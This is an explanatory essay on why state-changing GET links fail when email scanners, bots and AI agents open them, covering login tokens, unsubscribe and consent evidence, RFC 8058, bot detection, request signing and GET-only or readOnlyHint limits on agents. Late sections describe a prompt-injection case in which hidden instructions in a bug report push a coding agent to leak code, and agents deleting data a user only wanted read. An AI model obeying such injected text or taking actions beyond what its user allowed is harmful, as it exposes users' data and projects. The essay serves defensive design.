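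Developers can also get this remedy wrong. *Email Templates*, a guide from the database and login provider Supabase, suggests a page with a button that contains the original confirmation link. Clicking the button sends a GET request, so a scanner that opens the page and follows its links would still use up the token. On the page described above, the scanner would have to submit a form to do that.

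**A form that submits itself.** To spare users the second click, some developers add one line to the confirmation page:

```
<script>document.forms[0].submit()</script>
```

Maria's browser loads the page, runs the script and sends the POST before she has time to read anything. A scanner that only fetches the source never sends the POST, so the token stays unused. But a scanner with a full browser runs the script and submits the form just as Maria's browser does, and the server accepts the POST because its token is valid.

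Auth0 chose this design for its verification links. The form submits itself unless the customer turns on a setting that makes every user press the button. In August 2021, an Auth0 employee wrote in *Verification Link gives page that says "Error"* that the design worked because link checkers "won't click buttons or execute javascript". Two months earlier, another developer had written that a Microsoft product seemed to be submitting such forms automatically. The developer who recorded the 20-second interval also had a page of this kind, and the request that used up his token was a POST from a Microsoft address.

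The self-submitting form complies with HTTP's rule about methods, since only the POST changes state. But it defeats the purpose of the rule, because the POST no longer shows that anyone decided to make the change.

Under the rules in Ghost's *Fixed SingleUseTokens being cleared on boot*, an unused link is valid for 24 hours. Once used, it expires ten minutes after the first use or after three uses in total, whichever comes first. If Maria's link followed these rules, the scanner's visit at 09:00:20 would make it expire at 09:10:20. If she were in a meeting until 09:30, she would be locked out as before.

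Three uses are also just enough for a scan at delivery, a background scan when Maria clicks, and her own login. If a second security product scanned the link, she could find no uses left. During the ten minutes, anyone else with a copy of the link can log in. The remedy works only for logins, because an approval link still takes effect the first time a scanner opens it.

A site can email a short code instead of a login link, which leaves a scanner nothing to open. Supabase recommends a six-digit code as one answer to Safe Links, and the forum software Discourse also offers a code, described in *Easier account signup using email codes*. Ghost added codes for a different reason, according to its post *One-time codes for sign in*. Links work badly in the browsers built into mobile apps, while a code logs readers in on the page where they started. However, Ghost sends a link along with the code,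 and a scanner can still open that link.

A code that people can type is short enough to guess. Six digits allow a million combinations, so an attacker with five attempts has a 1 in 200,000 chance. Without a limit, 1,000 attempts a second for 15 minutes would cover 900,000 combinations, a 90% chance of success. Firezone's *Email sign-in code could be brute-forced* describes this kind of mistake in the company's remote-access service. The code was too easy to guess and stayed valid for 15 minutes, and the service limited wrong guesses only by IP address, so an attacker with many addresses could have kept trying. A code is also easier to steal, because an attacker can trick Maria into typing it into a fake site and then use it on the real one.

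tracker.example can tie the link to the browser that requested it. When Maria asks for the link, the server sets a cookie in her browser and then accepts the token only in a request that carries the same cookie. The scanner doesn't have the cookie, so the server refuses its request and leaves the token unused. This also stops the attacker who registers with Maria's address, because the link goes to her mailbox instead of his, and the scanner that opens it there doesn't have his cookie.

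The cookie has to use the Lax setting because Maria's browser would not send a Strict cookie when she clicked the link in webmail. For the same reason, Microsoft warns that sites relying on Strict cookies may ask people to log in again when they open links from Teams, its chat program.

Maria can no longer request a link on her computer and open it on her phone. The link also fails if her mail app opens it in its own browser. A site cannot use this method for invitations or approvals, because the recipient never requested the email and has no cookie to match.

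The recipient's company can instead exempt a site's links from scanning, as The Plugin People advise. Maksym's company did this for Auth0's unblock links, and it worked. But on Kwitny's thread, another administrator warned that an exemption in Safe Links might stop the filter from rewriting links but not from opening them. Kwitny therefore turned off the anti-phishing checks for every message from the address that sent the approval links, and acknowledged that anyone who forged that address would now get past them too.

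## Unsubscribe and confirmation links as evidence of consent

When a scanner uses up a login link, Maria finds out as soon as she tries to log in. If it opens an unsubscribe link, she may never find out, because the only sign is that some emails stop coming. Suppose that tracker.example sends a monthly newsletter. Each copy of it contains an unsubscribe link of its own. When someone signs up, the site first emails a confirmation link. After a visit to each link, the server's log might contain these lines:

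```
2026-11-03 09:00:20  GET /confirm/h3Ny7RwE2s
2026-12-01 09:00:20  GET /unsubscribe/q8Zt4Lm1Xc
```

tracker.example treats the first line as Maria's agreement to receive the newsletter and the second as her wish to leave. Each line proves only that somebody or something had the address and sent a GET, and a scanner's visit would produce the same lines. A false unsubscribe costs Maria some emails she wanted. A false confirmation brings her emails she never asked for, and it also gives the company a record that she agreed to them.

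### Accidental unsubscribes and the junk button

Spam filters have good reason to open unsubscribe links. In CircleID's *One-Click Unsubscription*, the email consultant John Levine imagines a criminal who sends deliberately dull spam with a fake unsubscribe link to malware. If filters skipped such links, the malware would reach everyone who tried to unsubscribe.

If the server unsubscribes people on GET, the filter unsubscribes them when it checks the link. *I love RFC 8058 and you should, too*, a 2022 post on the email delivery blog Spam Resource, reports that this has happened "too many times". This causes the most trouble when a company sends its newsletter to its own staff, the company's scanner opens the links, and the chief executive complains that the newsletter has stopped coming.

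A confirmation page with a button stops most scanners from unsubscribing people, as it does for login links, but people leaving a mailing list have less patience than people logging in. Levine writes that unsubscribe pages often make incomprehensible demands and many people find it easier to press the junk button until the messages go away. Yahoo's *Subscription Hub* warns senders that people who can't unsubscribe easily may block them or report them as spam.

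Such reports also hurt delivery of the sender's other mail. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* tells senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never to let it reach 0.3%. For a company that sends 5,000 messages a day, 0.3% is 15 reports. A few readers who give up on a confirmation page and report the newsletter as spam could therefore help push it into other subscribers' spam folders.

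Mail providers wanted to unsubscribe people automatically when they pressed the junk button, but confirmation pages also prevented that. A program would have had to find the right button on a page it had never seen, and Levine reports that attempts to write such programs didn't work very well. Many providers instead reported junk complaints to the senders but, on advice from their lawyers, often removed so much information that the senders couldn't tell whom to unsubscribe.

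### RFC 8058: unsubscribing by POST

Levine worked out a remedy with people at Gmail, AOL and Optivo, a German bulk-mail company. The IETF published it in 2017 as RFC 8058, *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* (Levine and Herkula, 2017). The sender puts two lines in the message's header, the part that mail programs read but mostly don't display:

```
List-Unsubscribe: <https://tracker.example/unsubscribe/q8Zt4Lm1Xc>
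List-Unsubscribe-Post: List-Unsubscribe=One-Click
```

The `List-Unsubscribe` line has been a standard since 1998 and gives an address for leaving the list. The `List-Unsubscribe-Post` line is new, and it tells the mail provider that the address accepts one-click requests. When Maria presses the "Unsubscribe" button that her mail program shows above the message, her provider sends this:

```
POST /unsubscribe/q8Zt4Lm1Xc HTTP/1.1
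Host: tracker.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded
Content-Length: 26

List-Unsubscribe=One-Click
```

When the server receives a one-click unsubscribe request by POST, it removes the subscriber from the list at once, without showing a page. If a GET request arrives for the same address, the server should return a confirmation page and leave the subscriber on the list. CSA's *One-Click List-Unsubscribe Header* (2017), a guide from an association of bulk senders, recommends this approach, as does Spam Resource. A scanner that opens the address then doesn't unsubscribe anyone, and subscribers can still leave with a single click.

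The standard also requires the request body to contain only the name and value shown above, in either of two encodings that browsers use for forms, so the URL has to identify both the recipient and the list. An earlier draft, Levine and Herkula (2016), *Signalling one-click functionality for list email headers*, let senders add their own values to the body. The final version forbids this because a malicious email could otherwise make a mail provider fill in and submit a form on somebody else's website.

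The request must not contain cookies or login details, because they could let the sender connect the unsubscription with Maria's earlier visits to its site. The server must not answer with a redirect, because many browsers have turned a redirected POST into a GET. On tracker.example, that GET would load the confirmation page, but nobody would be there to press the button.

### The signature and the hard-to-forge address

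The sender must sign the message with DKIM, a digital signature system that a domain's owner uses to vouch for a message and its signed parts. The signature must cover both unsubscribe headers. If the signature is missing, the provider should not offer one-click unsubscribing for that message.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the signer owns the unsubscribe URL. Suppose tracker.example had used a guessable URL, `/unsubscribe?list=news&user=maria`. A spammer could put that URL in the header of a message, sign the message with his own domain and send it to Maria. If she reported the spam and agreed to unsubscribe, her provider would send the POST to tracker.example, which would remove her from a newsletter she wanted to keep. The 2016 draft would have blocked this by requiring the URL's domain to match the signing domain, but the final standard has no such requirement.

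Levine and Herkula recommend that the address of an unsubscribe link contain a part that outsiders can't forge, such as `q8Zt4Lm1Xc`, and that the server check it. A spammer can't produce the right value for a subscriber unless he has seen one of her newsletters. Anyone who has seen one, such as a colleague she forwarded it to, can still unsubscribe her. Levine and Herkula accept this because the same was already true of ordinary unsubscribe links.

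### Who has to consent

Under RFC 8058, a mail provider "MUST NOT perform a POST on the HTTPS URI without user consent". The standard doesn't specify when or how the provider must obtain that consent. Levine had in mind a small window that asks people who press the junk button whether they also want to unsubscribe. But the standard doesn't clearly prohibit a provider from putting a clause in its terms of service instead and unsubscribing people whenever they report junk.

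Levine and Herkula also want providers to be able to unsubscribe closed or abandoned mailboxes. They note that nobody is there to press a button, but don't explain how an absent owner consents. The practical harm is small, since nobody reads those mailboxes, but the example fits poorly with an absolute ban.

The server can't check whether the recipient consented, because it generally can't tell where a POST came from. A one-click POST is better evidence of consent than a GET only because scanners usually send GETs and mail providers have agreed not to send the POST unless the recipient asks them to. Levine concedes that not everyone follows the rules about GET and POST, but says the web "usually does" work that way.

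The 2016 draft of RFC 8058 stated that GET and HEAD should never trigger a change of state. The final standard dropped that sentence and left existing uses of the `List-Unsubscribe` address unchanged. A sender can therefore add the new `List-Unsubscribe-Post` header, handle the POST correctly and still unsubscribe anyone whose scanner opens the address. RFC 8058 doesn't forbid this, although it breaks HTTP's general rule that GET requests shouldn't change state.

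### The Google and Yahoo rules

The standard was optional for seven years, until Google and Yahoo required one-click unsubscribing from companies that send marketing email in bulk. Google's *Email sender guidelines* took effect on 1 February 2024, and both companies gave senders until June to add the headers. The table combines information from Google's two pages with Yahoo's *FAQs* and the Subscription Hub page.

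| | Google | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts | Anyone who sends "a significant volume"; Yahoo won't give a figure |
| Which messages | Marketing and subscribed messages, but not receipts or password resets | Marketing messages, with the same exceptions |
| What the header must offer | A POST as defined in RFC 8058 | Preferably a POST as defined in RFC 8058, but Yahoo also supports an email address |
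| Time to remove the person | 48 hours | Two days |
| Penalty for missing headers | No help from Google with delivery problems | Mail may go to the spam folder or bounce |

Once a company reaches the threshold, Google permanently counts it as a bulk sender. In November 2025 Google announced stricter enforcement, including rejection of some messages, but it says it doesn't reject messages or mark them as spam merely because they lack one-click unsubscribing. Yahoo's rule was still looser in July 2026, when *Yahoo bulk sender requirements*, a guide from the email security company Palisade, described the POST method as "highly recommended".

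Neither Google nor Yahoo reports what share of senders comply. The rules give large marketing companies a strong reason to add the headers, but a company that sends 500 newsletters a day has much less reason.

### Links in the body of the message

RFC 8058 covers only the unsubscribe URL in the email's header. The unsubscribe link at the bottom of a newsletter is an ordinary link that sends a GET request when opened, and scanners can find it as easily as the recipient can.

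Google requires a clearly visible unsubscribe link in the message body as well as in the headers, but it lets the body link lead to a preferences page. AWS, which many companies use to send bulk mail, also tells customers that this link may open a confirmation page. A sender can therefore let recipients unsubscribe with one click through the header while requiring a second click to confirm when they use the body link.

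Some senders thought the rules required one-click unsubscribing in both the email header and the body. In *Google Sender Guidelines*, a 2023 thread on Adobe's forum for marketers, a user hesitated to adopt one-click links because scanners were already inflating the company's click counts and might now cause false unsubscribes. The accepted answer was that Gmail's requirement applied to the header. A sender who misread the rule and made the body link act on GET would have let scanners unsubscribe people who hadn't asked to be removed.

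The body link also remains the only way for many readers to unsubscribe. Gmail shows its own unsubscribe button only for messages that pass its automated checks, so a new or little-trusted sender can add both headers correctly and still not get the button. Sign-up confirmations have no equivalent header, so the confirmation link is always in the body, and mail programs have no standard way to confirm a subscription with a POST request.

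### The American opt-out rule

US law limits what senders can require of people who want to unsubscribe. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 allows companies to send commercial email without permission, but they must stop within ten business days of a recipient opting out. A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule, published in the Federal Register (2008), prohibits senders from charging a fee, demanding any information beyond the email address and "opt-out preferences", or requiring any step except "sending a reply electronic message or visiting a single Internet web page". CustomsMobile's *Prohibition on charging a fee or imposing other requirements on recipients*, a copy of the regulation checked in February 2026, has essentially the same wording.

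Companies asked the FTC to let them verify who was opting out, citing risks such as typing errors, identity theft and sabotage by competitors. The FTC replied that extra steps would not reduce these risks, and that sending more personal data would give hackers more to intercept. It also refused to let senders show an advertisement before completing the request. Requiring a login would stop email scanners from unsubscribing people, but ESPC (2008), a trade body for bulk senders, told its members that the FTC's rule prohibited logins and account confirmations.

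A confirmation page with one button appears to comply. The recipient visits a single page, and because the rule lets the sender ask for opt-out preferences, it implies that the recipient may have to fill in or press something there. However, the rule doesn't mention buttons, and a strict reader could call pressing one a further step. Requiring the recipient to answer "Are you sure?" on a second page would clearly not comply.

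The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reviewed the rule in *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing Rule* (2019) and kept it unchanged. Two commenters had suggested that the rule encourage or require the method in RFC 8058. The FTC declined because nobody had supplied evidence of the costs, and because it saw "potential pitfalls" in writing technical standards into regulations. Google and Yahoo required the method five years later without a change in the law. They give senders two days to honor an unsubscribe request, while the FTC allows ten business days.

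Other commenters wanted companies to obtain consent before sending anything, and some wanted recipients to confirm that consent through an emailed link. The FTC answered that requiring prior consent would go beyond the Act. A false confirmation therefore seldom determines whether a newsletter is legal in the United States, because the sender didn't need consent.

### Double opt-in in German and Austrian courts

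In the European Union, a company generally needs consent before it sends marketing email to individuals, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires it to be able to prove that consent. Most court decisions on confirmation links come from Germany. In a case published in Gesetze Bayern (2021), Bavaria's collection of court decisions, a court ordered a company to stop sending advertising emails without consent or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

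Companies usually try to prove consent by double opt-in, in which a person enters an address on a website and the company adds it to the list only after someone responds to an email sent to that address. An Austrian ruling on JUSLINE similarly defines the procedure as consent in two stages. According to the law firm GÖRG's note *Die Entscheidung des OLG München* (2013), Germany's Federal Court of Justice recognised the method in 2011, and advertisers have practically no other effective way to obtain consent. In the procedure GÖRG describes, a click on the link completes the registration, which is the design the W3C labelled incorrect in its mailing-list example.

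In an older German decision reported in Medien Internet und Recht, someone who had received a request to confirm a subscription asked the court to forbid such emails. The court called double opt-in a suitable way to filter out false registrations and noted that the recipient could prevent further emails by not responding. That protection fails if a scanner opens the confirmation link, because a recipient who does nothing is still added to the list and recorded as having agreed.

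The records that German companies keep might not reveal the mistake. bevh's *Double Opt In 2.0*, a guide from the German e-commerce association that cites the data protection authorities, advises companies to log the time of the confirmation click and the IP address it came from. Publicare's *Ist Gated Content noch zeitgemäß?* adds that the Federal Court of Justice requires a printout of the confirmation email, and that a company without one can't call an expert witness on whether its procedure worked. A company could meet all these demands with an accurate record of a scanner's click. The IP address might belong to a security company, but nobody would know without looking up its owner.

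The parties in the reported disputes have mostly not argued about whether a person or software followed the link. In the Munich case that GÖRG discusses, a tax adviser's office received a confirmation email and sued the sender even though a person or software had followed the link. Mondaq's *Kassel Local Court confirmation email in double opt in process not spam* reports that the Munich court in 2012 and a Berlin court in 2019 treated the confirmation email itself as unlawful advertising. The Kassel court disagreed in 2022.

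No European court seems to have ruled on a case in which a party blamed a confirmation click on a scanner. The GDPR requires a clear affirmative act by the person concerned, so a scanner's visit should not count as consent. Since the company has to prove consent, a recipient who could show that her employer's scanner opens links would have a good argument, though she would first have to know about the scanner.

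A confirmation link can help to show who agreed, but even a click by the right person may not prove valid consent, because it can't show that they were free to refuse. *Verstoß gegen Koppelungsverbot bei erzwungener Einwilligung in Erhalt von Newslettern bei Online-Shop* (OLG München, 2026) concerns an online shop that required customers to accept its newsletter to register. The Munich appeal court held that this breaches the GDPR if customers have no real choice.

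### How often scanners click

Nobody seems to have published a measured rate at which scanners trigger unsubscribe or confirmation links. Levine and Herkula write that anti-spam software "often" fetches the URLs in email headers, and the marketer on Adobe's forum had seen scanners distort click counts, but neither source gives figures. Spam Resource doubts that false unsubscribes run into the millions. All these sources approach the problem from the sender's side, and senders have an interest in blaming software for lost subscribers.

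The missing number matters because even a low rate of scanner requests can make the evidence unreliable. Suppose tracker.example sends its newsletter to 10,000 people and 20 of them want to unsubscribe. If scanners open the unsubscribe link in 0.2% of the messages, they add about 20 false requests, and about half of the people the server removes wanted to stay.

For sign-ups, suppose 90% of people who really signed up open the confirmation link, and 2% of those whose address somebody else entered open it by mistake. A click is then 45 times as likely after a genuine sign-up as after a false one. If scanners also open one link in ten, regardless of who signed up, the server records a visit after 91% of genuine sign-ups and 11.8% of false ones, and the ratio falls to about 8. At a company whose scanner opens every link, the ratio is 1, so a visit is no evidence of consent.

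## Telling an automatic request from a person's

If tracker.example could recognise scanners and ignore their visits, a click on a confirmation link would be good evidence again, and the site could keep all its state-changing links. The server would delete the project when Maria opened `/projects/7/delete`, but would only return a page when a program did. Some Drupal contributors wanted to treat BingPreview this way, and at least two login companies sell products that do this.

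The distinction between an automatic request and a person's combines three separate questions: whether the client is a program, whose program it is if so, and whether a person intended the action. A browser is also a program, but in the table it counts as a person while it carries out that person's click.

| Request | Is the client a program? | Whose program? | Did a person intend the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
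| Maria clicks "Delete" beside project 7 | No | – | Yes |
| Maria clicks "Delete" in the wrong row | No | – | No |
| Her browser prefetches the delete link | Yes | The browser maker's | No |
| A scanner opens her unsubscribe link | Yes | The security company's | No |
| Her mail provider sends a one-click unsubscribe request | Yes | The mail provider's | Yes |

A site can ignore all automatic requests only if none of them does something a person wants. The mail provider's POST in the last row is an exception that sites already have to handle. A site that ignored it would keep mailing someone who had asked to unsubscribe, so RFC 8058 defines a distinct form for that request.

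### How login companies sort clicks

Descope's *Checking for Email Scanners* describes a login flow that checks whether a scanner may have opened the emailed link. A visitor that appears to be a scanner gets a confirmation page, while everyone else goes straight to the step that uses up the token. Stytch, another login company, detects scanners with a device-recognition product it sells. When it detects one, it doesn't count the visit as a login attempt, and the token stays unused.

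This documentation shows that companies sort clicks in practice, but neither company gives an error rate. Mistaking a scanner for Maria is the worse error for Descope to make, because it locks her out, while mistaking her for a scanner only means she has to press one more button.

Even a good detector can leave more false unsubscribes than real ones. Suppose scanners open the unsubscribe link in 1,000 of the 10,000 copies of tracker.example's newsletter, and 20 readers want to leave. If the detector recognises 95% of the scanner visits, it still lets 50 through, compared with 20 real requests.

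### The signals and how they fail

Most programs name themselves in the user-agent line of their requests, but any program can copy another's name, sometimes for a legitimate reason. Meunier and Major note in their IETF draft standard for signed requests that an agent may present itself as Chrome so that pages display properly. When Willison inspected a request from ChatGPT's agent in August 2025, its user-agent line named Chrome.

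IP addresses are harder to fake, but lists of them go out of date. Cloud companies rent the same addresses to one customer after another, and *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) says a list of such addresses goes stale within a week. Looking up an address worked for Kwitny, who had already noticed the false approvals and had time to investigate, but it works less well for a server that must immediately classify a request from an address it has never seen.

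Marketers have tried using timing to keep scanners out of their click counts. Suped, which sells email-testing tools, suggests reviewing clicks that arrive within ten seconds of delivery. But it warns that Safe Links may also check an address when a person clicks, in which case one of two nearly simultaneous requests is genuine. A person waiting for a login email may also click within ten seconds, and some scanners return later because a criminal can replace a safe page after the email arrives. The easiest case is a click recorded before the message arrives, but in a 2016 thread that Devraj began on Adobe's forum, Sanford Whiteman pointed out that whether this happens depends on how the recipient's mail system is built.

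A visitor that opens every link in an email within seconds is probably a scanner, and Insider One's *Email Bot Clicks* lists this among the symptoms. But the server has to answer the first request before it receives the others that would reveal the pattern, and scanners may test only a sample of the links. In *Do link scanners (bot clicks) ever click twice on the same link?*, a marketer, Denise_Greenbe7 (2019), tried counting only people who had clicked a link at least twice, and still found eight to ten people from one company on her list. In another thread, *Bot or Not?*, Chris Wilcox objected that her rule would also throw out real people's first clicks.

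A decoy link is invisible to readers, so whatever opens it is almost certainly a program. However, a scanner may open the unsubscribe link before the decoy. *Bot opens and clicks*, a guide on Adobe's forum, says that decoys make reports more accurate but don't stop the clicks as they happen. Some scanners never open the decoy, because they visit only one or a few links, such as the company's logo. A site could hold each unsubscribe request for an hour and cancel it if the decoy is opened in that time. *GDPR & reporting* says that marketers have tried a 45-minute wait, but it reports no satisfactory solution and raises the worry that scanners' clicks could be recorded as consent. Such a delay is also impractical for login links, because people expect to log in right away.

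Device fingerprinting combines many details of a browser, such as its fonts, plugins and screen size, and looks for combinations that real devices don't have. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) cites a study in which researchers had 20 bot services send traffic to a test site, and 45–53% of it evaded detection. A further check for inconsistent fingerprints reduced evasion by 45–48%, which would still leave about a quarter of the traffic undetected. Those services sell traffic meant to pass as human, so mail scanners might be easier to catch, though scanners also have reasons to pass as human.

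### Why scanners disguise themselves

A search crawler benefits from identifying itself because most site owners want their pages to appear in search results. If a mail scanner identified itself, a phishing site could show it a harmless page and show the fake login form only to the victim. *A Whole New World* (2025) calls this practice cloaking and warns that sites can single out AI agents in the same way.

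Cloaking is routine among criminals. *PhishParrot* (2025) reports on 2,421 phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for building fake sites. About 82% of the kits checked the visitor's user-agent line, and about 69% checked the IP address. The paper also cites an evaluation of 23 security crawlers, which found that they were poorly disguised because they used too few different fingerprints and too narrow a range of IP addresses. To get past cloaking, the PhishParrot system looks up similar earlier attacks, chooses a browser profile likely to pass for a victim's, and visits the site with that profile.

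Phishing sites and tracker.example therefore use the same signals to recognise a scanner. Any change that helps a scanner avoid detection by phishing sites also makes it harder for honest sites to recognise. A security company could have its scanner identify itself only to reputable sites, but the sites that most need scanning have no reputation yet, and these often include small sites like tracker.example.

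Scanners could also get past a confirmation page. *From Past to Present* (2025), a survey of methods for detecting malicious links, describes phishing sites that hide behind pop-up alerts or verification challenges, which automated visitors often can't get past. Security companies therefore have a reason to build scanners that click through these obstacles, and such a scanner could press "Confirm" as well.

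### Signed requests

Programs that want recognition can now prove which service sent them. The method is called Web Bot Auth, and Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the IETF's current draft. The agent's operator holds a private key and publishes the matching public key on its own website. Suppose a browser agent from agent.example is using Maria's session and opens her delete link. With invented and shortened values, its request would look like this:

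```
GET /projects/7/delete HTTP/1.1
Host: tracker.example
Cookie: session=k3Qz81
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1796115620;expires=1796115680;
    keyid="poqkLG";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:YWdlbnQt:
```

The brackets after `Signature-Input` list what the agent signed. Here that is the name of the site it is visiting (`@authority`) and the line that names agent.example. The signature also covers the times at which it was made and expires. The server checks it as follows:

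1. It fetches agent.example's public keys from a fixed address on that site, or uses a copy it fetched earlier.
2. It picks out the key that matches `keyid`.
3. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, and checks the signature against that text and the key.
4. If they match and the signature hasn't expired, the server knows that somebody holding agent.example's private key signed those parts of the request.

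The draft lets the agent choose whether to sign the method and path. The example omits them, so anyone who obtained a signed request for a help page could copy its three signature lines into a request for the delete link and use them until they expire, though they would still need Maria's cookie. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of at most 24 hours, and Cloudflare, which first proposed the system, suggests about a minute. The signature on the ChatGPT request that Willison inspected covered the method and path and was valid for an hour.

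A valid signature traces a request to the website that publishes the sending program's key. Meunier and Major write that it doesn't show "whether the Agent is benign, or whether the request is authorized". The draft also doesn't cover users' identities or how a user could delegate authority. Browserbase, which rents out browsers for agents, promised that signing would let it "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents, but the protocol has no way to do that.

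A server also can't use the system to tell which requests come from people. Most requests carry no signature, and mail scanners have good reason never to sign theirs. According to the draft, a missing signature doesn't show whether the sender is a person, a program or somebody trying to hide.

### Adoption in 2026

Cloudflare published the proposal in May 2025, and companies started using it long before the IETF took it up. The working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, but it isn't a standard yet.

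OpenAI signs its cloud browser's requests, according to the company's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. Google's agent signs only some of its requests, according to Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, which advises sites to keep checking IP addresses too. Meta began signing some requests from its personal agent, Muse, around 12 October without announcing it. The security researcher who noticed, quoted in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026), still saw relatively few signed requests and concluded that sites would still need fingerprints.

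AWS (2025) added the check to its web firewall and lets verified AI agents through automatically. That is a sensible default for a firewall meant to keep out impostors and floods of traffic. But if a verified agent requests `/projects/7/delete`, the firewall passes the request on and the server deletes the project.

### Automatic requests made for a person

Refusing a prefetcher or a scanner costs the user nothing, because if Maria wants the action, her own click comes later. That is why a server can safely turn away any request with a prefetch header. When Maria hands a task to an agent, no click follows. Suppose she gives her agent one of these instructions:

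- "Delete project 7."
- "Clear out the projects we've finished."
- "Summarise my project list."

In the first case, Maria wants the deletion. In the second, she wants it only if the agent is right that project 7 is finished. In the third, she doesn't want it at all, and the agent has opened the link while looking for something to read. The server receives the same path, cookie and signature in all three cases. If it ignores all robots, it refuses a deletion that Maria asked for, and if it accepts robots with a valid signature, it deletes a project that she only wanted to read about.

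Companies disagree about whether an AI agent acting for a user counts as a robot. Google treats its agent's visits as the user's own, so robots.txt doesn't apply to them, and Search Engine Journal advises site owners who want to block the agent to use the tools they would use against a human visitor. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents as intermediaries that hide the user from the site. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare now gives its customers a scrambled user ID, which lets them block one abusive account without blocking everyone who uses the same agent. The ID distinguishes one user of an agent from another, but it doesn't show what the user told the agent to do.

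Engineers at the IETF are also working on ways for an agent to show what its user has allowed. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) points out that a site may need proof of permission without needing to know who gave it. Such proof would help with the third instruction if Maria had allowed the agent only to read. It wouldn't help much with the second, because she would have had to allow deletions in general, and the agent could still pick the wrong project.

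Some agents won't present any proof. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, warns that agents working in a customer's own browser may be indistinguishable from the customer. It advises checking signatures and permissions where they exist, and also limiting the action itself, such as with a spending cap, a way to undo it, or fresh confirmation from the person before anything irreversible. If tracker.example deletes the project on the first GET, it can't ask Maria to confirm the deletion first.

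## Whether GET-only access makes an AI agent read-only

If a site can't tell what an agent's user wanted, the agent's developer can at least limit what the agent sends. The simplest limit is to allow GET requests and block POST, PUT and DELETE. Some companies call the result read-only, on reasoning that runs as follows:

1. The tool sends only GET requests.
2. GET is a safe method.
3. So the tool changes nothing.

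The meaning of "safe" changes between the second line and the third. In HTTP, a method is safe if the client using it doesn't ask for a change, so the two premises establish only that the tool doesn't ask for one. The conclusion is about what happens on the server, and it follows only if every site the tool can open uses GET only for requests that don't change state. On popular sites, about one in ten state-changing requests uses GET.

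Even the weaker conclusion, that the agent didn't ask for the deletion, is doubtful when a language model picks the link. Unlike a prefetcher, a model can read the word "Delete" beside the address and open the link in order to delete project 7.

### Products that treat GET as harmless

Docker's *Fetch Tool*, the documentation for a tool Docker supplies to agent developers, calls the tool "read-only" because "only GET requests are supported". The model gives the tool one or more addresses and receives up to 1 MB of content from each. The model can't add a request body or choose headers, but whoever sets up the agent can attach fixed headers to every request, and these typically contain login credentials. If one held a key to Maria's account, a GET for `/projects/7/delete` would delete her project. Docker advises developers who attach credentials to list the hosts that may receive them. This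 stops the tool from sending the key to other hosts, but it doesn't protect project 7 if tracker.example is on the list.

By default, the tool also blocks connections to private network addresses, because a malicious page could otherwise send the agent to a company's internal services or admin pages. Developers can lift this block for an agent that needs internal documents. Some internal services have no login because only staff can reach them, so a GET without credentials may be enough to change something on them.

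OpenAI has used the HTTP method to decide when ChatGPT asks for permission. Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose, can call outside services through "actions". According to OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions*, a developer can flag an operation, such as booking and paying for a hotel room, as "consequential", and ChatGPT then asks the user every time. For other operations, it offers an "always allow" button. If the developer sets no flag, ChatGPT treats GET operations as not consequential and all others as consequential.

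Suppose that the developers of tracker.example describe their delete link to ChatGPT like this:

```
/projects/{id}/delete:
  get:
    operationId: deleteProject
    x-openai-isConsequential: true
```

If they leave out the flag in the last line, Maria gets the "always allow" button, and once she presses it, ChatGPT can delete more projects without asking her. The server would accept each request because actions can work through a user's account. Microsoft 365 Copilot uses the same flag with a similar default, and Microsoft tells developers to flag any operation with side effects.

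OpenAI is phasing out its version of this default. *Configuring actions in GPTs* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard date for retiring custom GPTs in the affected Enterprise workspaces, with some exceptions until February 2027, and says that the change will cover all ChatGPT plans. Custom actions don't transfer automatically to plugins, which replace custom GPTs. Plugins describe their tools with a read-only label instead of relying on the HTTP method.

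OpenAI describes the method limit in Codex, its coding agent, more modestly. The cloud version of Codex has no internet access by default while the agent works. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that developers who turn access on can restrict it to certain domains and, "for enhanced security", to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. The page's example of an attack is a bug report with hidden instructions that make the agent send code history to a stranger's server by POST, which the method limit would block. Willison thought the advice wise, because OpenAI's preset list of allowed domains had 71 entries and any of them might provide a way to leak data. GitHub describes its own coding agent's firewall in terms of domains and URLs, and also gives data leaks as the reason for it.

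### The readOnlyHint label

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to tools, many of which other companies run. The server that provides the tools sends the application a list of them. Since March 2025 each entry can include labels that describe the tool's behaviour. If tracker.example offered such a server, its list might include this:

```
{
  "name": "get_project",
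  "description": "Show one project",
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

A server's author sets `readOnlyHint` to true to declare that a tool doesn't modify anything. Applications most often use labels like this to decide when to ask the user for confirmation, according to the project's own review of them (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An application might run a read-only tool at once but show a dialog before a destructive one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* states that ChatGPT respects `readOnlyHint` and treats any tool without it as a write action, which needs confirmation by default.

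An application that trusts the `readOnlyHint` label relies on the server's developers, much as a browser that trusts GET does. The developers of tracker.example decide whether a GET request can delete something, and they would also decide whether their delete tool carries the label. Neither protocol checks these choices. When the labels were still a proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how an application could use a flag that it couldn't trust. The project decided to call every label a hint and require applications to distrust hints unless they trust the server. It acknowledges that, in practice, most applications assume that a user who installed a server trusts it.

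| | GET in HTTP | `readOnlyHint` in MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes it true or false | The site's owner | The tool's author |
| What it applies to | A single request | Every call to the tool |
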